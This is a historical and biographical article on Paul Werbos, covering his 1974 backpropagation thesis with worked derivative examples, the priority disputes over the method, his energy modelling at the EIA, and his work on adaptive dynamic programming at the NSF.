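# Paul Werbos: the author of the 1974 backpropagation thesis and his career in government science

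## How did Werbos come to backpropagation, and what did his 1974 thesis prove?

Paul J. Werbos (born 1947) is an American mathematician and social scientist. His 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard described a general way to calculate how a result depends on every quantity that went into it. Werbos called the method "dynamic feedback"; engineers now call it backpropagation and use it to train nearly all neural networks. He worked for the US government for most of his career, first forecasting and then managing research grants at the National Science Foundation.

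### Why networks with several layers would not train

A neural network is a system of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes on an output that depends on the sum. An experimenter trains the network with examples instead of writing rules for the task, comparing its outputs with the right answers and changing the weights until the two roughly agree.

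Researchers knew how to train a single layer of units by 1960, but a single layer can learn only a limited set of rules. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, give the standard example. With two on-off inputs there are sixteen possible rules for producing an on-off output, and one unit can learn fourteen of them. The two it cannot learn are reporting whether its inputs match and reporting whether they differ. The unit in effect draws a straight line through the space of possible inputs and answers "yes" on one side of it, and no straight line separates the matching pairs from the mismatched ones. As the number of inputs grows, the learnable rules become a tiny fraction of all possible rules.

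Adding a second layer removes this limit, because later units can combine the answers of earlier ones, but it makes the network harder to train. The right answer for an output unit is known, so its error can be measured, but nobody knows what a unit in the middle (a "hidden" unit) should have put out, so it has no obvious error to correct. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried to train several layers at once, failed, and moved to signal processing. Frank Rosenblatt, inventor of the single-layer network he called the perceptron, tried rules of thumb for passing error signals backwards, without much success. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what single-layer networks cannot do, and added a pessimistic guess about deeper ones. Olazaran's 1991 thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, which draws on interviews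 with many of the participants, describes their book as the final step in settling the argument against neural networks for nearly two decades.

The units were part of the problem. Most researchers used units that switched abruptly from off to on, following a 1943 model of the nerve cell by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. With such units, a slight change in a weight usually leaves the output the same and occasionally flips it, so there is no slope to follow towards a better answer. Widrow said in a later interview, quoted in Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, that the method needs a smooth response and that his units all had sharp steps.

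### Logic, economics and Freud

While still in high school, Werbos took the bus to Princeton for a graduate course in logic with Alonzo Church, a founder of the theory of computation. According to the National Space Society's *Paul Werbos Biography*, he then took two degrees in economics, at Harvard and the London School of Economics, partly to find a mathematical model of intelligence spread over many separate agents. He returned to Harvard for a doctorate in applied mathematics. Along the way, he spent the summer of 1968 at the RAND Corporation looking for a usable measure of success in the Vietnam War. He told that story in a 1993 interview for the oral history *Talking Nets*, and Bernard, a contributor to a mailing list on the history of computing, has circulated it. In 1969 Werbos received a Harvard master's degree in mathematical physics, with a minor in decision and control.

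Werbos's reading matters more here than his degrees, though almost all the evidence for it is his own testimony. In 1964, his supervisor at a summer research job had him study *The Organization of Behavior*, in which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when both are active together. In *How Freud Gave Us Backpropagation and Links to Jung* (2025), a post on his blog drpauljohn, Werbos recalls quickly seeing that such a rule could not even match ordinary linear regression. The objection is sound because Hebb's rule measures correlation. If two inputs tend to rise together but only one affects the outcome, the rule strengthens both connections. Regression can separate their effects because it estimates how the outcome changes with one input while the other is held constant. Werbos concluded that a learning rule would need derivatives,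 the rates of change of the result with respect to each weight.

Werbos took his larger aim from a chapter by Minsky that he read as a boy in *Computers and Thought*, an early collection on artificial intelligence. The chapter suggested that a machine might reach human-like intelligence through reinforcement learning, by acting, receiving rewards, and learning to get more of them. John von Neumann's writings persuaded Werbos to treat this as a mathematical problem, and he based his models of the brain on the book about games and utility that von Neumann wrote with Oskar Morgenstern. He reasoned that a system that learns to pursue goals needs a part that learns how the world works, and backpropagation began as the method for training that part.

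Werbos's most surprising source was Sigmund Freud. Before Werbos reached high school, a school friend, the son of a neurologist, explained Freud's early theory of the mind to him. In a passage that Liu reproduces, Werbos wrote that if A causes B, a forward association grows from A to B. If B then acquires an emotional charge, some of that charge flows back to A, in proportion to the charge on B and the strength of the association. Freud called what flowed "psychic energy". If "charge" is taken to mean the amount by which the final error depends on a unit, and "strength of the association" to mean a weight, this is close to a description of one step of backpropagation. Werbos traces the idea of turning Freud into mathematics to an article he published in 1968, six years before the thesis. No one else can confirm his account of how he got the idea, but the mathematics does not depend on it.

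### Getting the thesis past Harvard

Werbos first proposed the method to a professor in 1970 or 1971, when his project for a computing course had failed and he needed another. He offered Yu-Chi Ho, a Harvard control theorist, a small demonstration of how to train a network with several layers to recognise patterns such as written characters. Ho did not believe it. In his interview with Robert J. Marks for Mind Matters' *The National Science Foundation and Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, Werbos recalls Ho saying "Not in a million years", and in the *Talking Nets* interview he adds that Ho made him take an incomplete in the course and told him to prove some theorems. Werbos has been inconsistent about Ho's role. In 1993 he said Ho was on his committee, but he told Marks that Ho was not on the thesis committee, though a close friend of Ho's was.

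In 1972 he proposed a much bigger plan to the faculty. The proposal, which he has since posted online, describes a whole intelligent system. One part uses backpropagation to learn how the world changes over time, and another uses that knowledge to choose actions, a line of work he later called adaptive dynamic programming. The design is meant to fit the brain. By his account, the committee said this was too much for one thesis and that he should pick out a piece they could understand. They also wanted him to find a patron with a reputation in the field.

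None of the three candidates (Stephen Grossberg, Jerome Lettvin and Minsky) would do it. Grossberg, already an established theorist of neural networks, told Werbos the work was either wrong or already done. Lettvin, a neuroscientist, disliked any talk of purpose in the brain.

Werbos has described his dealings with Minsky at least three times, and the accounts differ. He told Olazaran that in 1970 or 1971 Minsky looked at his papers, found them unpromising and did not want him at MIT. In the 1993 interview, he said Minsky was worried about reputation, because biologists held that a nerve cell produces only ones and zeros and nobody would believe two outsiders who disagreed. The version he gave Mind Matters includes an offer of co-authorship, for which he is the only source. He says he told Minsky that the problem in *Perceptrons* had a solution and proposed that they publish it together to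 spare Minsky embarrassment, but Minsky declined because the brain modellers would turn on him.

Other sources support some of the surrounding story. When Olazaran asked Minsky about research funding, Minsky said that someone had had the idea of backpropagation early on. He could not recall the name until Olazaran suggested Werbos, and then he agreed at once. He called the idea trivial and said he had not thought it practical, because it needed about 100,000 repetitions and such procedures tended to get stuck at a solution better than its immediate neighbours but far from the best. Olazaran takes this as a memory of Minsky's meeting with Werbos. The evidence is a little weaker than that, since Minsky was speaking after Werbos had begun to press his claim in print, and his quoted words don't mention a meeting. Still, Minsky had no reason to flatter Werbos, and he accepted that Werbos had had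 the idea. Liu also confirmed part of Werbos's account of the argument over nerve cells. Werbos says he showed Minsky recordings in a neurophysiology textbook in which cells fire in volleys of varying strength, so that a smooth unit is a fair model of them. Liu found such recordings in the book.

Without a patron, Werbos cut the proposal to a paper of about twenty pages on training a multilayer network and made it as obvious as he could. He says the committee now accepted that the method would work but objected that it was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. His funding had stopped, and he lived for about three months in a friend's room in a Boston slum, eating soybean and chicken-neck soup. The chairman of applied mathematics told him that his thesis could not be in this area.

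The political scientist Karl Deutsch gave Werbos a way to earn the degree. Deutsch, whose well-known book *The Nerves of Government* compared governments to nervous systems, had a forecasting problem that a string of graduate students had failed to solve. He argued to the committee that solving it with Werbos's method should be enough for a degree. The committee agreed, and Deutsch became the thesis adviser.

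In these interviews the Harvard faculty seem obstinate and rather silly. Werbos was fairer to them in *Backpropagation Through Time*, a 1990 tutorial, where he called their concern about his calculations "legitimate". The calculations were complicated, and he had not yet shown they were valid. The demand for a proof led to the most lasting part of the thesis.

### The chain rule for ordered derivatives

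The theorem concerns any calculation whose quantities can be ordered z₁, z₂, and so on up to zₙ, followed by the final result T, so that each depends only on those before it. In a network, the early quantities can include the weights, the outputs of the units come later, and T can be the error.

Two different questions can be asked about how an early quantity affects T. The ordinary partial derivative, ∂T/∂zᵢ, looks only at the formula for T and asks what happens if zᵢ rises a little while everything else in that formula stays fixed. Werbos's ordered derivative, which he marks with a plus sign as ∂⁺T/∂zᵢ, asks what happens if zᵢ rises a little and every later quantity is then recalculated. It is the total effect, direct and indirect. The theorem gives it as:

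∂⁺T/∂zᵢ = ∂T/∂zᵢ + Σ (∂⁺T/∂zⱼ) · (∂zⱼ/∂zᵢ), summing over all j greater than i

In words, the total effect of zᵢ on T is its direct effect plus, for each later quantity zⱼ, the direct effect of zᵢ on zⱼ multiplied by the total effect of zⱼ on T. The sum counts each chain of influence from zᵢ to T once, because each chain has exactly one first step. The partial derivative covers that first step, and the ordered derivative of T with respect to zⱼ covers the rest of the chain.

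A small example has one weight w and one input x:

a = w·x
b = a²
T = 3b + a

If x = 1 and w = 2, the forward pass gives a = 2, b = 4 and T = 14. The backward pass starts with b, which affects T only directly, at a rate of 3. The quantity a affects T directly, at a rate of 1, and also through b, which changes at a rate of 2a = 4 per unit of a. Its ordered derivative is therefore 1 + 3·4 = 13. The weight w affects T only through a, which rises by x = 1 per unit of w, so T also changes at a rate of 13 per unit of w. As a check, raising w from 2 to 2.01 raises T from 14 to 14.1303, an increase about 13 times the change in w.

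In the usual notation, "the derivative of T with respect to a" could mean 1 or 13, depending on what the writer is holding fixed. This ambiguity is harmless in three lines of algebra, but it easily leads to wrong answers in a large network or a model that runs over many time periods. Werbos gives this as his reason for preferring the new rule to the textbook one.

Working backwards also saves a great deal of computing. The figure of 13 for a is worked out once, and if a thousand weights fed into a, each would need only one more multiplication to get its own derivative. A single backward pass therefore supplies the derivatives for all the weights, and it takes about as much computing as a forward pass. The more obvious method is to nudge one weight, run the whole network again, note the change in the error, and repeat for every other weight. Liu mentions NETtalk, a network of the mid-1980s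 with 18,629 weights; by this method, one correction to it would have taken 18,629 extra runs. Minsky had once built a learning machine that estimated its derivatives one at a time in this way, and Werbos blamed that for its failure.

In a neural network, the backward pass starts from the difference between actual and desired output. Each unit adds up the feedback from the units it feeds, with each contribution multiplied by the weight of the connection, and multiplies the sum by the slope of its own response. This gives hidden units the error signal they otherwise lack. The derivative for a weight is the feedback at the receiving end times the signal from the sending end. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

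The theorem requires functions that are known and smooth, so the abrupt McCulloch–Pitts unit had to be replaced. It guarantees correct derivatives, but not that following them downhill leads to good weights, so it did not answer Minsky's complaint about getting stuck. That answer came much later, when large networks turned out in practice to find solutions nearly as good as the best.

### Nationalism, time series and the Cambridge Project

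Deutsch supplied his own theory of nationalism as the problem. The theory describes how people in a country become politically mobilised, by being drawn into public life and mass communication, and how far they assimilate to the dominant language and culture. Werbos had to turn it into equations, fit them to time-series data and use them to forecast.

Werbos used a type of statistical model known as ARMA, in which a forecast depends on both past values of a series and past forecasting errors. The dependence on past errors makes the model hard to fit. Suppose each error e at time t is calculated from the data and from the previous error multiplied by an unknown number θ. Changing θ alters the early errors, which then alter all the later ones. The standard Box–Jenkins method of the time was too slow for the job. But the errors are ordered in time, so the chain rule applies directly. To minimise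 the sum of the squared errors, the feedback to the error at time t is 2eₜ, its direct effect, plus θ times the feedback to the error at time t + 1. One sweep from the last year back to the first gives the derivatives for every parameter in the model.

Werbos describes this as the first practical application of backpropagation. Ten of Deutsch's students had reportedly tried the problem and failed (dozens, in a later telling), and Harvard awarded the degree in 1974. This is good evidence that the method made the model computable, but much weaker evidence that Deutsch's theory forecast nationalism well, let alone war and peace, which he had hoped it might predict.

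The work also solved Werbos's money problem. The Cambridge Project, a joint Harvard and MIT effort to build software for social scientists, took him on to add backpropagation as a command in its Time Series Processor, a package for econometric models. Once the command worked, the project offered him a full-time job, which he held while writing the thesis. He counts the program's manual, by Brode, Werbos and Dunn, as the first publication of the method, because MIT included it in a report to the Department of Defense. He recalls that at a party around that time, someone told him of a rumour that somebody had found a way to get all the derivatives in a single pass.

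Widrow and Lehr date backpropagation to 1971 and give Werbos's 1974 thesis, *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*, as its first publication. Olazaran points out that Werbos did not apply the method to neural networks in the thesis, though he commented on the possibility. Wiley reprinted the thesis in 1994 as *The Roots of Backpropagation*.

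## How much of the credit for backpropagation belongs to him?

An older version of Wikipedia's article on Paul Werbos makes the usual claim that his 1974 thesis "first described" how to train neural networks by backpropagation. This combines several separate achievements. Control theorists were doing the backward calculation by about 1960, and Seppo Linnainmaa published it in general form in 1970. Werbos proposed using it to train neural networks, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Werbos has a strong claim to the proposal, but that claim rests on a 1982 paper as well as the thesis.

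### The calculation before Werbos

Control theorists study problems such as how to steer a rocket so that it ends up in the right place. Let xₜ be the rocket's position and speed at step t, and uₜ the steering at that step. Together they determine the next state, xₜ₊₁. To improve the flight, an engineer needs to know how much the final miss, C, depends on the steering at every step. If λₜ stands for the effect of the state xₜ on C, then:

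λₜ = λₜ₊₁ · ∂xₜ₊₁/∂xₜ

effect of uₜ on C = λₜ₊₁ · ∂xₜ₊₁/∂uₜ

The engineer starts at the end of the flight, where λ is easy to find, and works back to the beginning. Henry Kelley published a version of this method in 1960 and Arthur Bryson another in 1961, both treating time as continuous. According to *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Stuart Dreyfus showed in 1962 that the chain rule alone was enough to derive the method, and in 1973, a year before Werbos's thesis, he used it to adjust the weights of a controller, which comes close to training a network.

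The rocket formula looks much like Werbos's theorem, but it is narrower. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, points out that the methods of the 1960s passed derivatives only from one stage to the stage before. They did not allow for links that skip a stage, and they did not save work where connections were missing. If each stage has 1,000 variables, the full table of effects from one stage to the next has a million entries. If each variable affects only ten in the next stage, 990,000 entries are zero, and Werbos's sum can leave them out. But for a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, the older method does just as well. The control theorists had most of what a simple neural network needed, but the neural network researchers of the day didn't pick it up.

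Some writers credit the method to a 1969 textbook by Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) notes that Robert Hecht-Nielsen, a neural network researcher, listed that book and Werbos's thesis as the two earliest known cases. Werbos finds this funny because of how Ho reacted when he presented the idea to him, but that reaction doesn't support Werbos's claim to priority. Ho could easily have published the calculation for control problems and failed to recognise it in a student's plan for reading handwriting.

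Linnainmaa's work is a more serious obstacle to crediting Werbos. In his 1970 master's thesis at Helsinki, Linnainmaa studied how rounding errors build up over a long computation by working out how the final result depends on every intermediate step. His method is as general and efficient as Werbos's, and he included working FORTRAN code. The method is reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and backpropagation is its application to neural networks. Linnainmaa did not refer to neural networks, as *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) acknowledges.

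Linnainmaa wrote his thesis in Finnish and did not publish a paper in English until 1976. Liu found that hardly anyone cited the thesis before the 2010s. Werbos took his idea to Ho in 1970 or 1971, and nothing in his accounts suggests that he had heard of Linnainmaa. Werbos probably reached the general method on his own, but he was not the first to publish it.

### From the thesis to the 1982 paper

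Werbos was not the first to train a network with several layers, either. Schmidhuber describes two earlier efforts. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Soviet Ukraine, built deep networks one layer at a time, fitting each layer by regression. In 1967 Shun-ichi Amari proposed training all the layers together by gradient descent, and he and a student applied the idea to a five-layer network in which two layers could learn. Werbos could still claim credit for combining a multilayer neural network with an efficient backward pass.

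The thesis goes some way towards that combination. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), also by Schmidhuber, refers readers to section 5.5.1 of the thesis for a discussion of neural networks. This fits Olazaran's finding that Werbos mentioned the possibility without carrying it out. Werbos agrees that econometric models came first, but he told Mind Matters that he had also planned applications to neural networks and sensitivity analysis, and had "pretty much implemented all of them by the time I was done". If he meant by the end of the thesis, his account is hard to reconcile with Olazaran's.

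There is independent evidence that Werbos had learning machines in mind from the start. Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, recalled that Werbos visited him in the spring of 1975, said enthusiastically that his thesis had to do with pattern recognition, learning machines and intelligent systems, and left him a copy. Kanal lost the copy under other papers. In the passage that Liu quotes, Kanal wonders whether he would have paid more attention if the title had mentioned multilayer neural networks instead of the behavioral sciences.

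Werbos had trouble publishing the details. By his account, a 1978 paper with a co-author named Titus announced dynamic feedback and mentioned its uses in AI, but the appendix explaining how to do it was cut to meet the journal's page limit.

According to Schmidhuber's 2022 history, Werbos explicitly proposed using the method to train neural networks in a paper on nonlinear sensitivity analysis, "extending ideas in his 1974 thesis". Schmidhuber dates the paper to 1981 in some places and 1982 in others, probably because Werbos gave it at a conference in 1981 and the proceedings came out the next year. Liu quotes a passage on the same subject, from either this paper or one from 1987, in which Werbos argues for smooth units.

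The Wikipedia sentence therefore needs adjusting. In 1974 Werbos published a general theorem and named neural networks as one possible use for it. He spelled out that use in the early 1980s, several years before the paper that usually gets the credit. He had already described it in his 1972 thesis proposal, but the proposal is only evidence of when he had the idea, not of when other people could have read it.

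Schmidhuber roughly credits Kelley with a precursor, Linnainmaa with the algorithm, Werbos with applying it to neural networks, and Rumelhart's group with an experimental demonstration. He is hardly a neutral judge, since he has long campaigned over who deserves credit for deep learning and admits that his history gives prominence to his own team's work. But he has no obvious stake in Werbos's share, and he gives Werbos less credit than Werbos's admirers do.

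### What the 1986 paper added

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described the method in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a four-page letter to *Nature* in 1986. The name was older than the letter, since Rosenblatt had written of "back-propagating" errors in 1962, but he meant his own rules of thumb.

The letter is important mostly for its experiments. In one, the network had to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. Symmetry can't be detected from any single input, so the network needs hidden units. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, it had learned the task with only two. Each hidden unit gave equal and opposite weights to matching positions on the left and right, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other pattern could cancel.

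The other main experiment used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to name the relative. The researchers trained it on 100 of the 104 such facts about the 24 people, and it got the remaining four right. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about nationality or age. Yet one hidden unit came to separate the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. These categories let the network apply what it learned about one family to the other.

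This was new, and neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos had shown anything like it. Rumelhart and his colleagues also reported that their networks very rarely got stuck in poor solutions, and that adding a few connections usually fixed the problem when they did. This was an early, small-scale answer to Minsky's main objection.

Hinton has described his own share in similar terms. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), he said that many people had invented backpropagation before 1986, and that his contribution was to show that it would learn useful representations. Two years later, during a public quarrel with Schmidhuber, he said press reports crediting him with the invention were "completely wrong" (Synced, 2020).

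### Did Rumelhart's group get the idea from Werbos?

The 1986 letter has four references, none of them to Werbos. It says that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had discovered variants independently. Werbos objects to the missing citation, and he also told Mind Matters that it was "false" that anyone had independently rediscovered the method. He declined to go into who had done what.

Werbos told one story that bears on the charge. He had joined the Energy Information Administration, part of the Department of Energy, in 1979, according to AGCI's *Paul Werbos*. In 1980, he says, his boss suddenly got money to study something that sounded like neural networks, and Werbos offered to do the work. The boss replied that the policy was to find the right idea and then give it to the right people, and that Werbos was not the right person, though his idea was right. By Werbos's account, the boss "funded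 the Rumelhart group". Later in the interview he was less definite, and said he thought this boss "was involved in funding them somehow".

Werbos does not name the boss there, but Charles Smith of the System Development Foundation, a private funder of research, is a good candidate. In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the book that came out of the same project, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) name the foundation and the US Office of Naval Research as their main supporters. They say the whole project owed a particular debt to "Charlie Smith, formerly of SDF", who saw the appeal of the approach early and helped provide money and computers. Smith appears to have worked at the Energy Information Administration before he joined the foundation, but the only evidence for that is informal recollection. He had certainly looked for people to fund. Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015) quotes a magazine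 profile in which Smith tells Hinton that he has been reading Hinton's papers and wants to support long-range, speculative research.

The dates fit reasonably well. In a January 1982 letter, the Salk Institute thanked a "Dr. Smith" for discussing a proposal to the same foundation by Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. If this was Charles Smith, he had moved by then. Rumelhart and McClelland say their project formally began in December 1981.

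So a former superior of Werbos may well have helped fund the work that made backpropagation famous, but the known funding came from a private foundation and the Navy, not the Department of Energy. Smith did not set up the group either. According to the Golden Goose Award, which honours federally funded research, Rumelhart and McClelland's collaboration grew out of National Science Foundation grants in the late 1970s.

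Funding the group also did not necessarily mean passing on the algorithm. Rumelhart denied having known about Werbos at all, saying in *Interview with David E. Rumelhart*, recorded for *Talking Nets* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1993), that he had "no idea" Werbos had worked on the method. He conceded that the group should perhaps have searched the literature better. He said he reached the method in 1982 by extending Widrow's single-layer rule, first treating the units as linear and then putting smooth curves back in.

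The group's early behaviour supports him. When Rumelhart explained the idea to Hinton in 1982, Hinton told him it would fail because units that started out identical would stay identical, and the network would get stuck in poor solutions anyway. Hinton went on to work on Boltzmann machines, a rival type of network, and as late as 1983 Rumelhart chose to lecture on a different learning method. People whose funder had given them a proven algorithm would probably have shown more interest in it. This account is their own testimony, and they had a reason to play down any debt, but it is easier to believe because it reflects rather badly on Hinton.

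Independent discovery was also quite possible, since Parker and Le Cun seem to have managed it at about the same time. It is conceivable that Smith mentioned the idea in conversation and that nobody remembered where it came from, but Werbos has offered no document or witness to show this. On present evidence, independent rediscovery is more likely.

That weakens Liu's verdict, which is the most generous to Werbos. Liu argues that Werbos deserves to be called the originator because he had both "priority and paternity," meaning that he was early and that neural network researchers took the method up from him after 1982. But in Liu's own account, Rumelhart reinvented the method without knowing of Werbos, and the field learned it from Rumelhart. Werbos clearly preceded the 1986 group, but it is much harder to show that the field got the method from him.

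### Prizes

Engineering societies have sided with Werbos. In 1995 the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, gave him its Neural Network Pioneer Award. Wikipedia says the award was for discovering backpropagation and other basic learning methods, including adaptive dynamic programming. In 2011 the International Neural Network Society, of which he had been an early president, gave him its Hebb Award, named after the psychologist whose learning rule he had rejected as a teenager. To Save the World's *Paul Werbos* says this award recognised a different contribution, his work on how such mathematics can explain learning in the brain. In 2022 he received the IEEE's Frank Rosenblatt Award.

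The best-known prizes went to other people. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Artibrains' *Learning by Backpropagating Errors* calls backpropagation central to that prize, but the Nobel announcement's account of Hinton's work was mostly about the Boltzmann machine, which Werbos thinks "basically didn't work".

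In January 2026, Robert Marks, the engineer who interviewed Werbos for Mind Matters, said in Mind Matters News' *Artificial Intelligence* that others had deserved the physics prize more than Hinton and Hopfield. He said his own choice "would probably be Paul Werbos" for inventing backpropagation in his thesis, and he also named Widrow. His guest, the engineer Donald Wunsch, is a close friend of Werbos and Widrow and rated them as highly as anyone in the field, but he also called Hinton's work phenomenal.

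## What did he do as a government forecaster, research funder and society president?

According to AGCI's biography, Werbos taught public policy at the University of Maryland for three and a half years after leaving the Cambridge Project, then spent a year as a mathematical statistician at the Census Bureau. He next worked at the Energy Information Administration (EIA), which produces the US government's energy statistics and forecasts.

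### Energy models at the EIA

His first job there was to check other people's models, some of them undocumented FORTRAN programs. He later became lead analyst for long-term energy futures and built several of the models behind the *Annual Energy Outlook*, the agency's main yearly forecast. His models covered energy demand in industry and transport, and oil and gas production.

The industrial model of those years was called PURHAPS, short for Purchased Heat and Power System, and it is almost certainly the one AGCI credits to Werbos. American industry had used less energy than expected since the oil shocks of the 1970s. The Energy Information Administration's *Statistical analysis of what drives industrial energy demand*, which documents the model behind the 1982 forecasts, attributes much of the apparent saving to changes in what the country made (less steel, for instance), a switch to electricity,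 and a slowdown in the long-term trend towards using more energy relative to labour and other inputs. It gives a much smaller direct role to high prices, which were the usual explanation. This affects forecasts of demand, because firms that had economised might use more energy if oil became cheaper, but lower oil prices would not reopen closed steel mills.

Much of the forecasting work involved small statistical choices. In slides for a conference talk, Werbos (2007) gave an example from an EIA model that predicted a state's energy use from its income. An analyst can fit energy use directly, or can divide it by income first and fit the ratio. Suppose a large state has an income of 100 and uses 100 units of energy, while a small one has an income of 10 and uses 20. The first method estimates about 1.01 units of energy per unit of income, because the large state dominates the sum of squared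 errors. The second counts the states equally and estimates 1.5. The two states together use 120 units, but the first estimate predicts 111 and the second 165. The first is better for a national total, but an analyst interested in a typical state might prefer the second. Werbos argued that the choice should depend on how errors will affect the person using the forecast.

According to the National Space Society, two of his official models used backpropagation. One must be the gas industry model he described in March 1989 in *Maximizing long-term gas industry profits in two minutes in Lotus*. It searched for the decisions that would earn the gas industry the most over the long run, subject to constraints. Improving such a plan requires the derivative of total profit with respect to each decision, and a backward pass computes all of these at once. The EIA could therefore run the model in the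 spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 on a personal computer, whereas the usual methods would have needed a mainframe. The agency used it for its official forecasts published in 1988. This is Werbos's own account, but he published it in an engineering journal while the forecasts were recent and his colleagues could have contradicted him.

A separate gas market model, which Werbos published in 1988, required an extension of the method. He used the derivatives there to find which parts of the model made its forecasts uncertain. The theorem in his thesis needs quantities that follow one another in order, but in a market price depends on the quantity sold and the quantity sold depends on price. Take a toy market in which d is the underlying level of demand:

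p = 1 + 0.5q
q = d − p

If d = 10, both equations hold at a price of 4 and a quantity of 6. Now raise d by 1. At first, the quantity rises by 1 and the price by 0.5. But the higher price cuts the quantity by 0.5, which lowers the price by 0.25, and so on. The price settles at 4⅓.

Following every lap of the loop would be slow in a model with hundreds of equations. The recurrent form of backpropagation lets the feedback values depend on one another too, and solves for them together. Let λp and λq be the total effects of p and q on the final price:

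λp = 1 − λq
λq = 0.5λp

The answers are λp = 2/3 and λq = 1/3. Since d feeds into q one for one, its effect on the price is also 1/3, the figure the laps converge on. Solving the original model may take many rounds of calculation, but finding its derivatives requires solving only this second set of equations, which is always linear. Werbos told Mind Matters that many econometric models have this "simultaneous recurrence", and he regarded the extension as the next generation of his method.

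### From the EIA to the NSF

Werbos gives two reasons for moving to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. At the Cambridge Project he had found that the main obstacle to doing anything dramatic was what the funding agencies wanted, and he concluded that he had to become a funder himself. He also disliked industry's influence on the Department of Energy. He repeats a staff joke that the department was already a private company, 60 per cent owned by oil and 40 per cent by nuclear power. At the NSF the powerful outsiders were university deans and the American Physical Society, and he thought they cared more about science.

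The National Space Society says Werbos was at the EIA until 1989, but he told Mind Matters that he started at the NSF in 1988. AGCI says he arrived at the NSF "full-time" in 1989, so he probably began part-time or on loan in 1988 and left the EIA the following year.

### Adaptive dynamic programming

When Werbos joined the NSF, he was still pursuing the larger aim of his 1972 thesis proposal, a machine that learns to make good decisions when their consequences come much later. His approach was adaptive dynamic programming (ADP).

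Dynamic programming is older than ADP and comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman. It starts with a utility function, U, which measures how well things are going at each moment. The value function, J, measures how good it is to be in a given state once the future is taken into account. Bellman's equation connects them:

J(state) = the maximum over actions of [U + discount × J(next state)]

The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A decision-maker who knows J only has to look one step ahead, because J already accounts for all the rewards after that.

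Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the discount is 0.5. Staying in A earns 1 a step. Moving from A to B earns nothing on that step and 3 on every step afterwards. Being in B is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, so J(B) = 6. From A, staying for ever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2, while moving is worth 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the best choice is to move, and J(A) = 3. A system that chose its moves by U alone would stay in A and earn 1 a step.

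For two states this is easy arithmetic, but the number of states grows very quickly. A machine described by ten measurements, each with ten possible levels, has ten billion of them. ADP therefore replaces the exact table of values with an approximation that a network can learn. A full system has three parts:

- The critic estimates J.
- The model predicts the next state from the present state and the action.
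- The action network chooses what to do.

The critic learns by adjusting its estimates to agree with Bellman's equation. In the example, if it starts by valuing B at 0, it receives 3 on the first step in B, so its new estimate is 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. The next is 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, followed by 5.25. The error halves each time as the estimate approaches 6. The system can make the right decision well before the critic's estimate is accurate. When the critic values B at 3, moving there seems to be worth 1.5, less than the 2 from staying in A. When it values B at 4.5, moving seems to be worth 2.25, so the system switches to the right choice.

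Backpropagation trains the action network by working backwards from the critic's estimate for the next state, through the critic and the model, to find how a small change in each action would alter that estimate. The action network then shifts towards actions that raise U and the estimate together. Werbos therefore wanted a method that could pass derivatives through any smooth system, not just a network in training.

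*Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, which Werbos wrote on his own time while at the NSF, compares this approach with conventional adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself to a machine whose properties drift. The conventional controller is designed to minimize the squared gap between the actual and desired state at the next step. His version first multiplies the gaps by a matrix of critic weights, so that some combinations count for more than others. (J here measures future penalties, so lower is better.) For example, a vehicle might be one unit past the mark where it should be at rest, and moving at a speed of one unit. The ordinary squared error is 2, whether the vehicle is moving away from the mark or back towards it. To take account of direction, a critic might instead use p² + ps + s², where p is the gap in position and s the gap in velocity. This gives 3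 for moving away and 1 for moving back.

In the same paper Werbos acknowledged that none of the established ways of training a critic for ADP had the kind of stability he wanted, even for simple linear systems without noise. Some variants were stable, but when he added randomness they nearly always settled on the wrong weights. He proposed new designs to fix this. He also wrote that the most impressive industrial success of neural network control so far was at Ford, and that most of Ford's work used backpropagation to look a fixed number of steps ahead, without a critic. He had invented backpropagation more than two decades earlier, while working toward ADP.

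Other people also worked on the problem, and Werbos acknowledged that they called much the same methods reinforcement learning, adaptive critics or neuro-dynamic programming.

### What he could fund, and what he did

An NSF program director helps decide which research the agency funds but does no research on its behalf. Outside reviewers read each proposal and recommend for or against it. Under NSF's *Collaborative Research in Computational Neuroscience (CRCNS)*, a program on which Werbos represented his division, the program officers then met to draw up the funding recommendations. They had to consider the reviewers' advice, each project's relevance, and how widely its benefits might spread. A director can also propose new programs and draft their calls for proposals, which is more useful to someone with a research agenda than helping choose among the proposals that come in.

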